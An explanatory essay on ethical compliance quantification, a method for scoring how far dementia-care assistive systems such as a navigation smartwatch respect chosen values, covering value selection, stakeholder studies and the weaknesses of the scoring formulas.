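# Measuring whether assistive systems respect a chosen set of ethical values

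## What does it mean to measure an assistive system's compliance with values?

An assistive system is a device, robot or program that helps a person do what illness, disability or age has made hard. *AI-assisted ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts interviewed found the category difficult to define and instead gave examples, which were reminder systems, orientation systems, smart homes and robots. A reminder system tells its user when a pill or an appointment is due. An orientation system helps someone who is lost. *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies* (Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues) describes a smart-home demonstrator and a robot demonstrator from a laboratory flat in Oldenburg. The smart-home demonstrator is an "all-off" button, linked to sensors that register who is at home, which turns off the lights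 and closes the windows. The robot demonstrator is an arm that points to the toothbrush and the toothpaste while a voice and a video explain what to do next.

Someone has to decide when an assistive system interrupts its user and whom it alerts, and these choices can respect or disregard things the user cares about. Designers can list the ethical values they want a system to respect and then measure how far its behaviour respects them. The most explicit method is ethical compliance quantification (ECQ), which scores how far a system's actions comply with a chosen list of values. Researchers have so far computed these scores mainly from simulated behaviour.

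ECQ came out of EIDEC, a German research project on monitoring and assistive technology in dementia care. The project ran from January 2020 to June 2023 and was funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The medical ethicist Silke Schicktanz coordinated it from Göttingen. Thomas Kirste's computer science group in Rostock developed ECQ, and partners in Oldenburg worked on assistive systems for home care and on the privacy of people with dementia.

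### A resident, a watch and a nurse

*Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System* (Shaukat, Põder and colleagues, 2023) explains its method through an invented nursing-home resident, Mr. Alois, who has Alzheimer's dementia. On his way to a one o'clock medical appointment, he gets lost and starts walking in the wrong direction. His smartwatch detects this and gives him a navigation hint, and he reaches the appointment without help from staff. On the way back to his room, he gets lost again. This time several hints fail, and the watch notifies the caregivers so that one of them can help him in person.

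Shaukat and colleagues associate Mr. Alois's trip out with autonomy, because he gets where he is going without a person leading him. They associate the trip back with beneficence, or acting for his good, because he would have kept wandering if the watch had not called the caregivers. The two values conflict when setting the call threshold (n_help in the papers), which is the number of failed hints after which the watch calls a nurse. At a threshold of zero, the watch calls a nurse as soon as it detects that he is lost. At five, he may follow or ignore five useless hints before anyone comes. An assistive strategy is the rule by which a system decides when and how to help, and the strategies in this example differ only in the threshold.

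Here, a value is something people think is worth protecting or promoting and use to judge conduct, such as safety or privacy. In an earlier version of their article, Schicktanz and colleagues place values within morality, the everyday use of principles in judging and deciding. They reserve the word "ethics" for philosophical reflection on what such principles mean and whether they are justified. Under this distinction, someone who scores the watch against a list of values is applying the list, and whether it is the right list is a separate question.

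Shaukat and colleagues based their own list on the four principles of biomedical ethics set out by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Respect for autonomy means letting people make and act on their own decisions. Beneficence means acting for another person's good. Non-maleficence means not causing harm. Justice means sharing out benefits and burdens fairly. The principles are more concrete than a general moral theory but more general than a verdict on one case, so anyone who uses them has to work out what each one requires in the situation and balance them against each other.

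All four values apply to the watch to some degree. Hints respect Mr. Alois's autonomy by letting him find his own way, but a nurse is more likely to get him there, which is a matter of beneficence. A badly timed hint may confuse him, a small harm that falls under non-maleficence. Justice matters because nurses have limited time, and walking him down a corridor leaves them less of it for other residents. In their first test, Shaukat and colleagues scored autonomy, beneficence and justice, each in a narrow sense, but not non-maleficence.

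### Three questions about a system and its values

Discussions of ethical technology tend to run together three questions that Shaukat and colleagues keep apart.

- Which values matter, and which take precedence when they conflict? Professionals in dementia care disagree about this among themselves.
- How do designers build values into the system's decisions? They may program general rules in advance, or train the system on many cases that people have already judged.
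- Do the system's actions, in use, comply with the values?

Each of these questions needs its own answer. Suppose a manufacturer equips a watch with an elaborate program for weighing autonomy against safety, but the sensors miss most wrong turns. The program then seldom has anything to weigh, and residents wander. A cheaper watch with good sensors, a fixed counter and nothing anyone would call moral reasoning might serve them better. ECQ addresses only the question about actions. Schicktanz and colleagues describe this as a shift in perspective from how to embed values in a system to how its actions reflect them in practice.

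Compliance depends only on what happens, so one can measure it for anything that affects what people are able to do, including things that make no decisions, such as buildings. Shaukat and colleagues note that a nursing home's layout alone can help residents find their way. Schicktanz and colleagues develop this idea into a thought experiment about planning a new care facility. The planners simulate residents walking between their rooms and the places they need to reach, compare the distance each resident walks with the straight-line distance, and check whether some residents have much longer detours than others. They can then rate competing floor plans for efficiency and fairness.

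The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* describes a real example on a smaller scale, a study in which five people with dementia got pictures to copy, coloured cups, magnifying mirrors and a consistent arrangement of things to help them care for their teeth. Four of the five became more independent at the task. If independence is one of the chosen values, the study is evidence that these aids supported it, and we would want the same kind of evidence about a smartwatch.

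A second advantage of this way of asking is that the values used for scoring need not be the ones the designers had in mind. An assessor can score the same record of the watch's behaviour first for someone who puts independence above everything, then for someone who puts safety first, and see how much the result changes. Shaukat and colleagues consider this a main attraction of the method because they doubt that a single agreed ordering of values exists.

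The drawback is that every result depends on the chosen list of values, so a watch can comply very well with a poor set. The word "ethicality" in the title of Shaukat and colleagues' paper is rather broader than what the method measures, so the quotation marks around it are appropriate.

### Why direct trials are hard

Researchers could test whether the watch complies by giving it to residents and observing what happens, but Shaukat and colleagues object that such experiments are expensive to organise and, because the subjects are vulnerable people, ethically questionable. A handwashing aid called COACH illustrates both objections.

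COACH consists of a camera above a washbasin, a screen, loudspeakers and a program that estimates which of five steps (water on, soap, rinse, water off, dry) the user has reached. When the user gets stuck, COACH plays a spoken prompt, then a prompt with a video, and finally calls a caregiver. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of the system with eight residents of a Toronto care facility, for which the researchers refitted a washroom and hired a caregiver. One resident dropped out with unrelated health problems, and the researchers withdrew another whose aggressive behaviour worried them. The other six each washed their hands under observation in forty sessions, one every weekday for eight weeks, half with COACH and half without.

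The five participants with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver's help when COACH was running, compared with 4.4 when it wasn't, and the caregiver had to step in 0.6 times per session instead of 1.7. But 152 of the 299 prompts that COACH gave to the six participants were false alarms, and one woman would ask what she had done and then tell the machine to shut up. Most of the false alarms told people to use the soap, often when they had already finished washing and were drying their hands.

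How badly this upset people is less clear than later accounts suggest. Schicktanz and colleagues, who use COACH as their warning example, write that in some cases it served only to prompt "fear and anger". In the trial report, Mihailidis and colleagues describe irritation, confusion and frustration, but judge that the errors did not seem to cause significant upset. *Affectively Aligned Assistive Technology for Persons with Dementia* (Joshi, König and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from researchers developing COACH further, describes "confusion or agitation" and suggests the cause may be a single style of prompting that suits some people and irritates others.

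Even on the mildest reading of the example, the trial exposed the fault with the soap prompts, which is a good argument for holding trials. But the people who experienced the fault had not agreed to the experiment themselves; their substitute decision makers had signed for them.

That arrangement is common, and it points to the limits of consent. *Informed consent in dementia research* (2025) describes three stages, in which researchers disclose what a person needs to know, discuss any questions, and obtain voluntary agreement from the person or a proxy. Dementia can interfere with each stage. The Swedish study protocol *Aging in Place* (2026) notes that many people can still give informed consent early in the illness, but that researchers later find it hard to tell whether consent is truly informed. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* (2026), staff on one hospital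 ward judged written consent too burdensome and asked for spoken assent instead, watching faces and body language for signs of refusal. These humane solutions establish that someone is willing to take part today, but not whether that person would rather have a nurse come after one failed hint or after five. Researchers also cannot count on asking afterwards, because many people with dementia cannot give designers detailed comments.

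Wearable devices have their own problems. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan, 2025) reviewed 58 studies, only 11 of which included a trial of any type. Seven days was a common wearing period. Participants forget the device or take it off, their acceptance of it varies over time, and the work of keeping it on and charged often falls to caregivers who are already under strain.

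Comparing strategies would take many more sessions. Shaukat and colleagues tried six call thresholds, from zero to five, in simulation. If each threshold needed ten sessions per resident, the length of one phase in the COACH trial, six residents would need 360 sessions in total, many of which would leave a lost person wandering while hints failed. A proper comparison would also need a group that got no help, which no care home could defend.

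The reasons for using simulation were partly practical. In the EIDEC final report, Schicktanz and colleagues say that the project built its simulation as a surrogate because the coronavirus pandemic had made it impossible to observe how residents and staff really behave. They do not offer simulation as a full replacement for tests with real people.

### The procedure in four steps

Shaukat and colleagues describe ECQ as two steps, defining the values and defining how to measure each one. Judging how well a system did requires two more steps, and counting all four is clearer because things can go wrong at each.

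1. Choose the values. The result is a value set, the list against which the assessors will judge the system. For Mr. Alois's watch it might contain just autonomy and beneficence. ECQ does not supply the list. Shaukat and colleagues call it a design decision, and expect a self-driving car to need a different one from a nursing home.

2. Define what counts as a violation. Each value needs a violation criterion, a rule saying which recorded events or durations count against it. Shaukat and colleagues suggest that physical intervention by a caregiver could count as a violation of a resident's autonomy. For beneficence one might count the time that he spends lost. The value set together with its criteria and formulas makes up a value model, and most of the ethical judgement in the procedure goes into writing it.

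3. Obtain a record of behaviour. This can be a log from a real watch, an observer's notes or the output of a simulation. It has to contain the events that the criteria mention. If nobody notes when a nurse takes Mr. Alois by the arm and when she lets go, no one can score his autonomy by that rule, however sensible the rule is.

4. Score the record and judge the result. Applying a criterion to a record yields a violation score, and lower is better. The arithmetic is usually simple. The judging is not, and Schicktanz and colleagues insist that people have to do it: whether a consequence is desirable or unacceptable is a matter for human reflection. Sometimes the judgement falls on the criterion instead of the system, because a score that offends common sense may mean that the definition was wrong, and then the assessors go back to the second step. On Mr. Alois's way back from the doctor, the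 rule about caregivers counts every minute at the nurse's side against his autonomy. Someone still has to decide whether those minutes were too many for a man who could not find his own room.

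## Which values go on the list, and who chooses them?

Someone has to write the list of values before anyone can score Mr. Alois's watch. The assessors can draw it from moral philosophy, literature reviews, law, or the people who will live and work with the watch. Autonomy appears in all four sources, but many other values appear in only some of them. People who use the same word for a value also often disagree about what it requires.

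### Principles, reviews and law

Shaukat and colleagues took their list from philosophy. They think it is not enough by itself to ask stakeholders, the people a technology affects, what they value, even though this lets assessors avoid choosing a moral framework. Choosing a single moral theory would tie the assessment to one that many people reject. The four principles of Beauchamp and Childress avoid this problem, and their inventors hold that they belong to a "common morality" that everyone shares.

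The four principles give assessors a short list they can defend, and they were a sensible choice for a first test. But they come from medicine in general and include nothing specific to a device that tracks its wearer's location. Privacy is not one of the four, and although an assessor can derive it from respect for autonomy, they might not think to.

Literature reviews are better at supplying such specifics, but their usefulness depends on who wrote the literature. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019) cites a review which found that the designers of 67 per cent of these technologies for dementia had made no explicit ethical assessment. The designers who had made one concentrated on autonomy, preventing harm and doing good, and gave less attention to privacy and fair access, so a list based on their practice would have the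 same gaps. The paper also cites two other reviews that highlight privacy, data security and cost.

Howes, Denier and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*, collected 64 papers on devices that track people who wander: 27 empirical studies, 18 ethical arguments and 19 papers on development. One theme was the wish to preserve what is good about wandering. It can be exercise or exploration, and it may mean something to the person even if no carer understands it. This gives an assessor a reason to hesitate before counting every minute Mr. Alois spends off the direct route as a harm. Howes and colleagues then asked 17 people to comment on their draft guidance, including older adults, relatives and patient advocates, but nobody living with dementia. They attribute this omission to a shortage of time, expected difficulties in recruiting, and a process that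 relied mainly on writing.

Designers are not free to drop values that come from law and human rights. Alzheimer Europe's (2010) guidelines on assistive technology for people with dementia include examples of ethical principles from legal documents and conventions. In Köhler, Perry and colleagues (2024), *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies*, a participant objects that locating and door-locking systems deprive people of their liberty and so need a judge's decision. Under the German Civil Code, carers need a court's decision before they use physical restraints.

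Broad declarations of rights are harder to apply. When discussing who may switch a device off, Köhler and colleagues cite the articles on self-determination in the United Nations Charter and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but those articles concern the self-determination of peoples rather than of patients. Even where the law is clear, it mostly sets limits, and no statute settles whether a nurse should come after one failed hint or after five.

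### Asking residents, relatives and staff

Interviews in and around Rostock produced a much longer list. In *Matching values to technology*, Köhler, Görß and colleagues (2022) used value sensitive design, in which developers work out whom a technology will affect, find out what those people value, and design accordingly. They interviewed ten people with dementia or a milder cognitive impairment, ten relatives and ten professionals. The first group averaged 84 years old and scored between 15 and 29 on a 30-point test of memory and orientation. Five of them lived in a nursing home, and the other five were current or former hospital patients. Seven of the relatives were spouses and three were children. The professionals were nurses, nursing assistants and therapists, half from hospitals and half from nursing homes.

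The interviewers asked what people did all day, where they needed help, and what had been hardest to get used to in the hospital or the home. They did not ask anyone to name values. The researchers then picked out 167 passages and decided which values each expressed. In one, a wife says that she no longer dares to let her husband go out alone, which points to safety. In another, a nursing assistant describes trying to leave patients as much freedom as possible.

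This produced 44 values, ten of which the researchers could not find in the earlier literature. They merged values that were related in meaning or supported one another into core values. "Autonomy" covers freedom, independence, deciding for oneself, and being useful. "Caring and empathy" covers nine values, including patience and devotion, and they put surveillance under "safety". Köhler and colleagues count 18 core values in their abstract but name only 16 in the article, and those 16 account for all 44 values.

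They then compared passages from different interviews to see which values support each other and which conflict, and drew these links as a network. Caring and empathy has the most connections and sits in the middle. Many of the links are supportive. For example, staff who know a resident can treat him as an individual, and a steady routine with familiar staff builds trust. The conflicts are more useful to someone designing a watch.

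| Values in conflict | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Caring and empathy, autonomy | Relatives overprotect a person, or move the person into a nursing home without consent |
| Caring and empathy, authenticity | A family passes off the nursing home as a rehabilitation clinic |
| Caring and empathy, justice | One or two residents take up most of a therapist's time |
| Privacy, community | Residents share rooms |
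| Privacy, safety | Carers keep a person under surveillance |
| Management, individuality | Fixed routines leave little room for personal habits |

Privacy, autonomy and authenticity emerged as the most endangered values. The interviewees blamed many of the conflicts on a shortage of staff and time. If they are right, some apparent clashes between principles on the ward arise because staff lack the time to uphold them, and a watch that saved nurses time could ease those clashes.

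The study has three weaknesses as a source for a value set. First, its values come from answers about daily life, difficult behaviour and arriving in care. The interviewers also asked about technology, but the researchers left those answers out of this part of the analysis, so someone still has to work out what the values mean for a device. Köhler and colleagues sketched four uses of technology, one of which is close to Mr. Alois's case. A smartwatch detects that a resident has left the living area and lost his way, and asks whether he wants to go to the group activity. If he says yes, it guides him there. If he says no or doesn't answer, it tells a carer where he is. The researchers describe this as promoting autonomy, participation and safety. But the watch also reports a resident who says no because he wants to take a walk, so including autonomy on the list does not rule out a design in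 which a refusal triggers an alert.

Another weakness is that the study pools the three groups. The network does not show whether a conflict between safety and privacy is a disagreement between residents and relatives or a tension each person feels, and Köhler and colleagues say future work should find out what each group puts first. They also acknowledge that they consulted people with dementia without giving them any power to decide.

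Who reads the interviews may also affect which values are found. A second researcher who checked the passages agreed with the first in about 91 per cent of cases. In the dissertation *Anwendung nutzerzentrierter Ansätze bei der Entwicklung sensorbasierter Assistenzsysteme für Menschen mit Gedächtnisstörungen*, which brings the study together with two others, Köhler (2025) treats such agreement as a sign of high objectivity. The agreement shows that colleagues read the passages alike, but the residents might have read them differently. The dissertation reports an earlier study by Kowe and colleagues in which people with dementia and relatives separately looked for values in the same interview passages, and only the people with dementia found autonomy and privacy there.

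The dissertation covers 57 people, 26 of them with dementia, and gives another count of the core values, 17. In its first study, 14 people with mild to moderate dementia described what they would want from a navigation aid. Twelve were interested in trying one. Four feared shame or stigma, and participants asked for an ordinary commercial device that would not show that they needed help. This concern emerged only when they were asked about a specific device, and none of the 44 values directly covers it, though dignity and privacy come close.

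In the dissertation's third study, Köhler and colleagues (2024) held discussion groups with 13 people, two of whom had dementia. The groups mostly raised questions: whether the device serves the resident's safety or the carer's, who may switch it off if the resident refuses its help, and whether and where a robot may touch people. They also warned against nudging, which they understood as discreet manipulation of people's choices.

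Participants held that walking with someone like Mr. Alois to an appointment has more ethical value than making sure he arrives at the right place on time, because the carer can talk to him on the way and see how he is. Shaukat and colleagues score punctual travel as beneficence and count time at a nurse's side against autonomy. They have no score for the company a carer provides. The two lines of research shared some funding. Shaukat and colleagues say their method can take values defined by stakeholders, but they used the principles in their own test.

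### Where people disagree

A longer list does not help much if people agree on the words but disagree about how to apply them to particular cases. Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals, mostly doctors and neuropsychologists, of whom ten were in Switzerland, six in Italy and four in Germany. They largely agreed that patients' autonomy and consent, careful handling of data, fair access, and human contact mattered. But they disagreed about robot pets such as Paro, a furry mechanical seal. One doctor felt that using one deceived patients and offended their dignity. Another interviewee compared it to a child playing with a toy car, saying that nobody betrays the child and the main thing is that the person feels comfortable. Both presumably want honesty and well-being, but they disagree about which matters more when the two conflict.

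The professionals also disagreed about remedies. Open-source development might make devices cheaper and so fairer, but one interviewee thought it could put data security at risk and leave it unclear who would be liable. Wangmo and colleagues interviewed no users or families. The interviewer had also raised the topic of cost, which may be part of why fairness was so prominent in the answers.

Disagreement within families is more one-sided. In *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed 18 American women who lived alone and received meals at home, along with ten of their adult children. None of the women appeared to have dementia. The researchers described three technologies and asked the mothers and children separately whether they would consider them.

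| Technology | Mothers open to it (of 10) | Adult children open to it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 | 7 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 | 6 |
| Web cameras | 1 | 7 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child favored the technology and the mother opposed it. Both groups defined privacy in nearly the same words, as being alone, unwatched and free to do as one likes, so different definitions don't explain the disagreement. But three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mothers' privacy at all, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras. All ten children also doubted that their mothers would understand the devices, though all the mothers could explain them.

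For the mothers, losing privacy also meant losing freedom and independence. One said a camera would make her afraid to take forbidden food from the refrigerator, and several wanted to decide for themselves what to tell their children about a romance. An assessor who lists privacy, freedom and independence separately may therefore count one loss three times.

The figures from ten pairs are only illustrative, but a larger study suggests that relatives are unreliable guides to what a person with dementia values. Berridge and Wetle cite a 2011 study in which Reamy and colleagues asked 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers about autonomy, burden, control, family and safety. The carers underestimated how much each of the five mattered to the person.

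Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu (2025), in *Misalignments of values and preferences*, analysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland and found that carers sometimes wanted more monitoring than older people did, and sometimes less. Some carers wanted alarms so that a resident would not lie injured for hours, while a woman in her nineties said of a fall that if it happened, it happened. A nursing-home carer described residents climbing over the foot of the bed to avoid a pressure mat that would call the staff. But other older people wanted a button or a sensor because they were afraid of being alone when something went wrong, and some carers questioned whether it made sense to prevent every danger at the end of a long life. A default threshold for calling for help based on "what residents want" would therefore be wrong for many of them.

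The University of Southern Denmark's *Ethical values in dementia care reveal shared principles* (2026) summarises a comparison of the national dementia strategies of 17 EU countries. Nearly all of them stress dignity, autonomy and person-centred care, but these terms mean different things in different countries. Some governments leave them as general visions, while others name fewer values and tie them to specific services. The researchers found no common basis for weighing the values when resources are short, but they add that Europe may not need a single ranking, since ethics depends on culture and context. Copying "autonomy" from a national strategy therefore gives an assessor very little to measure until someone writes down what would violate it.

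### Can people with dementia say what they prefer?

If relatives misjudge and professionals disagree, the obvious choice is to ask the person with dementia. The Rostock interviews show that many can describe what matters to them in conversation. Setting a call threshold is harder, because the person has to weigh those things against each other.

*Dyadic Discrete Choice Experiments Enable Persons with Dementia and Informal Caregivers* tested this in the Netherlands with 15 people with dementia and 15 carers. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers present two invented options that differ in a few features, ask which one the participant would choose, and infer from many choices how much each feature matters. The options here were home care packages shown on illustrated cards. People with dementia started with two features, such as personal care and social activities. After they made four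 choices without difficulty, the interviewer added another feature, up to a maximum of six.

Three of the 15 people with dementia could not complete a choice with two features. The other twelve managed at least three, and the median participant completed six choices. Twelve of the carers handled all six features. Participants who scored roughly four points higher on a cognitive screening test tended to manage one more feature. Only two of the people with dementia understood the task straight after the practice round, and most needed reminders throughout. Some forgot what a feature meant when it came up again, and some chose at random. Many found it hard to picture what they would need later.

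Mr. Alois might well be able to choose between a watch that calls a nurse sooner but shows staff where he is all day and one that calls later but doesn't share his location. He could not rank the 16 core values on the Rostock list this way, because comparing them two at a time would take 120 choices.

The researchers also had 14 pairs choose together. Some people with dementia could then handle more features because their carers explained the rules in familiar words. But when a carer gave an opinion, the person with dementia was likely to follow it. One participant turned down help with shopping, saying that it was easy to go by bike, and the carer answered that this had not happened for years. That answer corrects a factual mistake but also influences the choice, and it is hard to see how a carer could do the first without the second. Fifteen choice tasks appeared in identical form in all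 three rounds. Everyone agreed in ten of them, the carer's earlier preference prevailed in three, and the preference of the person with dementia prevailed in two. These numbers are too small to show whose preference usually prevails, but they support the researchers' advice to interview the carer separately first, then the person with dementia with the carer only assisting, and to hold the joint round some time later.

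For people with more advanced dementia, most of the professionals in the study by Wangmo and colleagues favoured advance directives, in which someone states early on which technologies they would accept. Some would also let carers withdraw that consent if the person later showed distress. Köhler and colleagues (2024) point out that planning ahead assumes people know how a device works and what their future will be like. Where individuals cannot tell designers what they prefer, *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification* (2024) uses value profiles, which are typical orderings of values found among a group of users.

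### A design decision, and what the sensors leave out

Shaukat and colleagues argue that knowing what stakeholders value does not settle which values belong on the list, because the values people hold may not be justified and some values matter whether or not any stakeholder holds them. In Berridge and Wetle's study, for example, seven of the ten adult children thought it unimportant that their mother fully understand a monitoring device, and nine were confident that they could talk her into accepting it. A value set based on their answers would put informed agreement near the bottom, but their opinions are a poor reason to rank it so low.

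The opposite worry is that experts will impose values of their own. Berridge and Wetle draw on work by Peine and Neven, who observe that people too readily attribute older adults' objections to a device to a dislike of technology. An expert who assumes this will learn nothing from a refusal. Appealing to a common morality does not remove this danger. If the four principles are common, they should come up in interviews. In Rostock, autonomy and justice did, but the interviewees' answers centred on caring and empathy. These are close to beneficence but not the same, since a resident can be helped to arrive at every appointment on time and still be treated with little empathy.

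Experts can help notice whose interests have been overlooked, such as the other residents who wait while a nurse looks for Mr. Alois. They have much less standing to tell him that something he cares about doesn't count. It would make sense to let either experts or people like Mr. Alois add a value, but require both to agree before removing one. Including a value that turns out not to matter gives the assessors one more score to produce, but if they leave out one that does matter, readers of the results won't know to ask about it.

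Howes and colleagues offer open questions instead of a fixed list of values. The questions cover the vision behind a tracking device, the process of using it and its impact, and are meant for families, care staff or developers to discuss together. Howes and colleagues require the discussion to include as many of those affected as possible, rest on reasonable evidence, be transparent and allow for revision, and they want someone to enforce these conditions. They say the questions alone won't produce a definitive answer. The questions can't be used to score a watch, but a care home could use the discussion to write a list of values and then score the watch against it.

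Shaukat and colleagues also leave the choice of values open, calling the value set "a design decision". This describes the method accurately, since the formulas don't determine which values to measure, but it is a less satisfactory answer to the question of who chooses. Designers normally make design decisions, so a manufacturer could choose the values on which its own product is assessed. A company whose watch is good at navigation but careless with location data would benefit from choosing autonomy and beneficence rather than privacy. Some standards limit the manufacturer's choice by prescribing a list. Without one, readers of a score need to know who chose the values, whom they consulted, and what they left out.

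Shaukat and colleagues want the value set to focus on values that the available sensors can observe, because nobody can score what isn't recorded. They think beneficence qualifies, since one can measure how well the watch guides a patient, but general emotional well-being might not. This filter selects values by how easy they are to detect, regardless of how much they matter. If it were applied to the Rostock list, with a watch that records positions, hints and calls, autonomy and safety would pass in some form, and so would justice if the log included how nurses spend their time. Authenticity, peace and respect would fail, as would caring and empathy, the value at the centre of the network.

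Much depends on what counts as "available". The researchers in the Toronto handwashing trial could report irritation and confusion because they were watching, and the professionals who wanted carers to look out for signs of distress were proposing a way to observe emotional well-being without sensors. The assessors could add a nurse's brief note on how Mr. Alois seemed when he arrived, though this would take staff time. A camera meant to detect his mood would take less, but only one of the ten mothers in the American study was open to having a camera. If neither option is acceptable, the assessors can still keep emotional well-being on the list and leave its score blank, to show that they considered it but could not measure it.

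## How does a value become something that can be counted?

Autonomy can't be counted directly, so an assessor has to count something that stands in for it. The assessor first picks one aspect of the value, then the recordable events that bear on this aspect, and then a formula that turns the events into a number. Schicktanz and colleagues skip the first step when they describe this procedure, although it leaves out much of a value's meaning. Shaukat and colleagues take this step openly, confining justice to the allocation of resources and saying that they measure only one aspect of beneficence.

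| Value | Aspect | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Getting about without a nurse leading the way | When a nurse starts and stops guiding the resident |
| Justice | How much time nurses have available | When a nurse sets off towards a lost resident and when she has finished guiding him |
| Beneficence | Reaching appointments without delay | When the resident leaves and arrives, and how long the route should take |

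The formulas are short, and 100 per cent is meant to be the best score on each:

- Autonomy = (1 − guided time ÷ total time) × 100
- Justice = (nurse's inactive time ÷ total time) × 100
- Beneficence = (nominal travel time ÷ actual travel time) × 100

A nurse is inactive when she is neither guiding a resident nor on her way to one. If a walk should take four minutes and takes Mr. Alois ten, he scores 40 per cent on beneficence. Shaukat and colleagues also call the justice score the nurse's efficiency and the beneficence score travel efficiency, and those names fit the formulas better.

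### Perfect scores for bad care

The autonomy formula subtracts only the time a nurse spends guiding a resident, so a lost resident whom everyone leaves alone scores 100 per cent. He gets the same score trying locked doors in the basement as he would walking to lunch on his own. People who value autonomy presumably want residents to reach their destinations by their own efforts, but the formula doesn't measure whether they arrive.

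The justice score measures nurses' free time, so nurses who never notice that anyone is lost score 100 per cent. In the simulation, nurses without the help of watches were free most of the time because they were generally unaware that anyone was lost. Schicktanz and colleagues score much the same quantity as "fairness", which they define as time available for other care. Whether a nurse uses the time for that, and with whom, does not affect the score. The simulated nurses wait in a common area until someone needs guiding, which Shaukat and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

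In the floor-plan thought experiment, fairness is instead one person's ratio of straight-line distance to distance walked, divided by another person's, so 1 is perfectly fair. A building where everybody walks three times as far as necessary still scores 1. Schicktanz and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that an equal detour is harder on a frail person than on a fit one, so people might rightly ask for a correction.

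Travel efficiency can reach 100 per cent when a nurse marches Mr. Alois past a friend he had stopped to greet and on to a therapy session he doesn't want to attend. If she hurries him there in a wheelchair, the score can exceed 100. The simulation could not reveal this problem because its residents never refuse guidance.

Shaukat and colleagues concede that their definitions are "over simplified" and say that they wanted to show how to use definitions, not to perfect them. One could also defend the formulas by saying that assessors should read the scores together. The man in the basement has perfect autonomy but very poor travel efficiency, and the forced march lowers Mr. Alois's autonomy score. This answers both cases well, but it relies on each kind of bad care lowering at least one score.

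### Rival definitions of autonomy and safety

Shaukat, Põder and colleagues, in the poster *Ethical Compliance Quantification*, score violations instead of compliance, so that lower is better. They offer two criteria for autonomy and two for safety:

- Autonomy I is guided time divided by total time, which is the earlier formula turned round.
- Autonomy II is the number of prompts from the watch plus the number of episodes in which a nurse guides the resident.
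- Safety I is the number of instances in which the resident is disoriented and neither the nurse nor the watch is helping.
- Safety II is the average time he takes to regain his orientation, over all episodes.

Readers can easily lose track of whether a higher score is better. A diagram on the same poster uses "autonomy" as the label for the share of time he is guided, so the score rises the more nurses lead him. Next to it is a "safety" score that falls the longer he is lost.

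The two autonomy criteria reflect different ideas of what autonomy protects. Under the first, only a person who leads Mr. Alois interferes with his autonomy, while under the second, a watch that tells him to turn left does too. The people in the Rostock discussion groups who warned against nudging would have reason to prefer the second. Schicktanz and colleagues describe a group of people with dementia who would accept directions from a device but would not want it to inform anyone else. For them, an assessor might count only calls to the staff. Assessors won't settle which of these criteria is right by measuring better.

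Schicktanz and colleagues first measured safety by the share of time a resident is disoriented. In their simulation, this made calling a nurse at once look less safe than waiting for five failed prompts, because the criterion counted a disoriented man as unsafe even with a nurse beside him. They judged the result implausible and changed the criterion to the time he is disoriented while no nurse is guiding him. The change seems right, but they found the fault by comparing the scores with common sense, and this check works only where we can already judge the answer that way.

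Bad care can also score well on the alternative measures. If the watch never prompts or calls and no nurse finds the resident, there are no interventions, so Autonomy II is perfect. A nurse who holds his arm all day reduces his disoriented and unguided time to zero. A watch that constantly gives useless directions does the same for Safety I, because the directions count as help. The average time to regain orientation improves if he gets lost more often, provided the extra episodes are short.

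An assistive system could score even better by locking a resident in his bedroom. Schicktanz and colleagues mention that such a system might lock doors depending on a resident's perceived cognitive state and an assessment of safety and privacy. Suppose it locks Mr. Alois in for the day. No nurse guides him and the watch has no wrong turns to correct, so the system gets perfect scores on both autonomy criteria. It also gets perfect scores on time disoriented, because he never loses his way, and on justice, because the nurses are free. Reading these scores alongside travel efficiency doesn't expose the problem, because he never sets out and so has no travel time to divide by. The assessors need another criterion, such as the time he spends behind a locked door, but they will add it only if someone thinks of locked doors beforehand.

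### One hour scored five ways

The following record is invented. Mr. Alois spends 60 minutes moving about the nursing home and gets lost three times.

Under strategy A, the watch calls a nurse at once. In each of the three episodes, he waits one minute for her, and then she guides him for four minutes.

Under strategy B, the call threshold is 5. In two episodes he finds his way again after two prompts and two minutes. In the other episode, five prompts fail over five minutes. He then waits one more minute for the nurse, who guides him for four minutes.

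He is recorded as disoriented until the nurse finishes guiding him. Strategy A therefore gives 12 minutes guided and 3 minutes lost and alone, while strategy B gives 4 and 10.

| Violation criterion (lower is better) | Strategy A | Strategy B | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: guided time | 20% | 6.7% | B |
| Autonomy: prompts plus guided episodes | 3 | 10 | A |
| Safety: time disoriented | 25% | 23.3% | B |
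| Safety: time disoriented and unguided | 5% | 16.7% | A |
| Safety: mean time to regain orientation | 5 min | 4.7 min | B |

Two definitions of autonomy rank the strategies in opposite orders, and so do the definitions of safety. The simulation results on the poster show similar reversals. A manufacturer who preferred strategy B could publish results for guided time and mean time to regain orientation, while a competitor selling strategy A could publish results for the other two criteria, and both would have counted correctly.

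Some of these differences are more robust than others. Time disoriented differs by only one minute, with 15 minutes under strategy A and 14 under B. If the nurse needed three minutes to guide him instead of four, A would do better on this criterion, with 20 per cent against 21.7, and also on mean time to regain orientation, with 4 minutes against 4.3. The mean also depends on when we count him as oriented again. If we do so as soon as the nurse takes his arm, the mean falls to 1 minute under A and 3.3 under B. Neither change affects the time he spends lost and alone, which is 3 minutes under A and 10 under B, so the case for calling B the safer strategy is weak even on this record.

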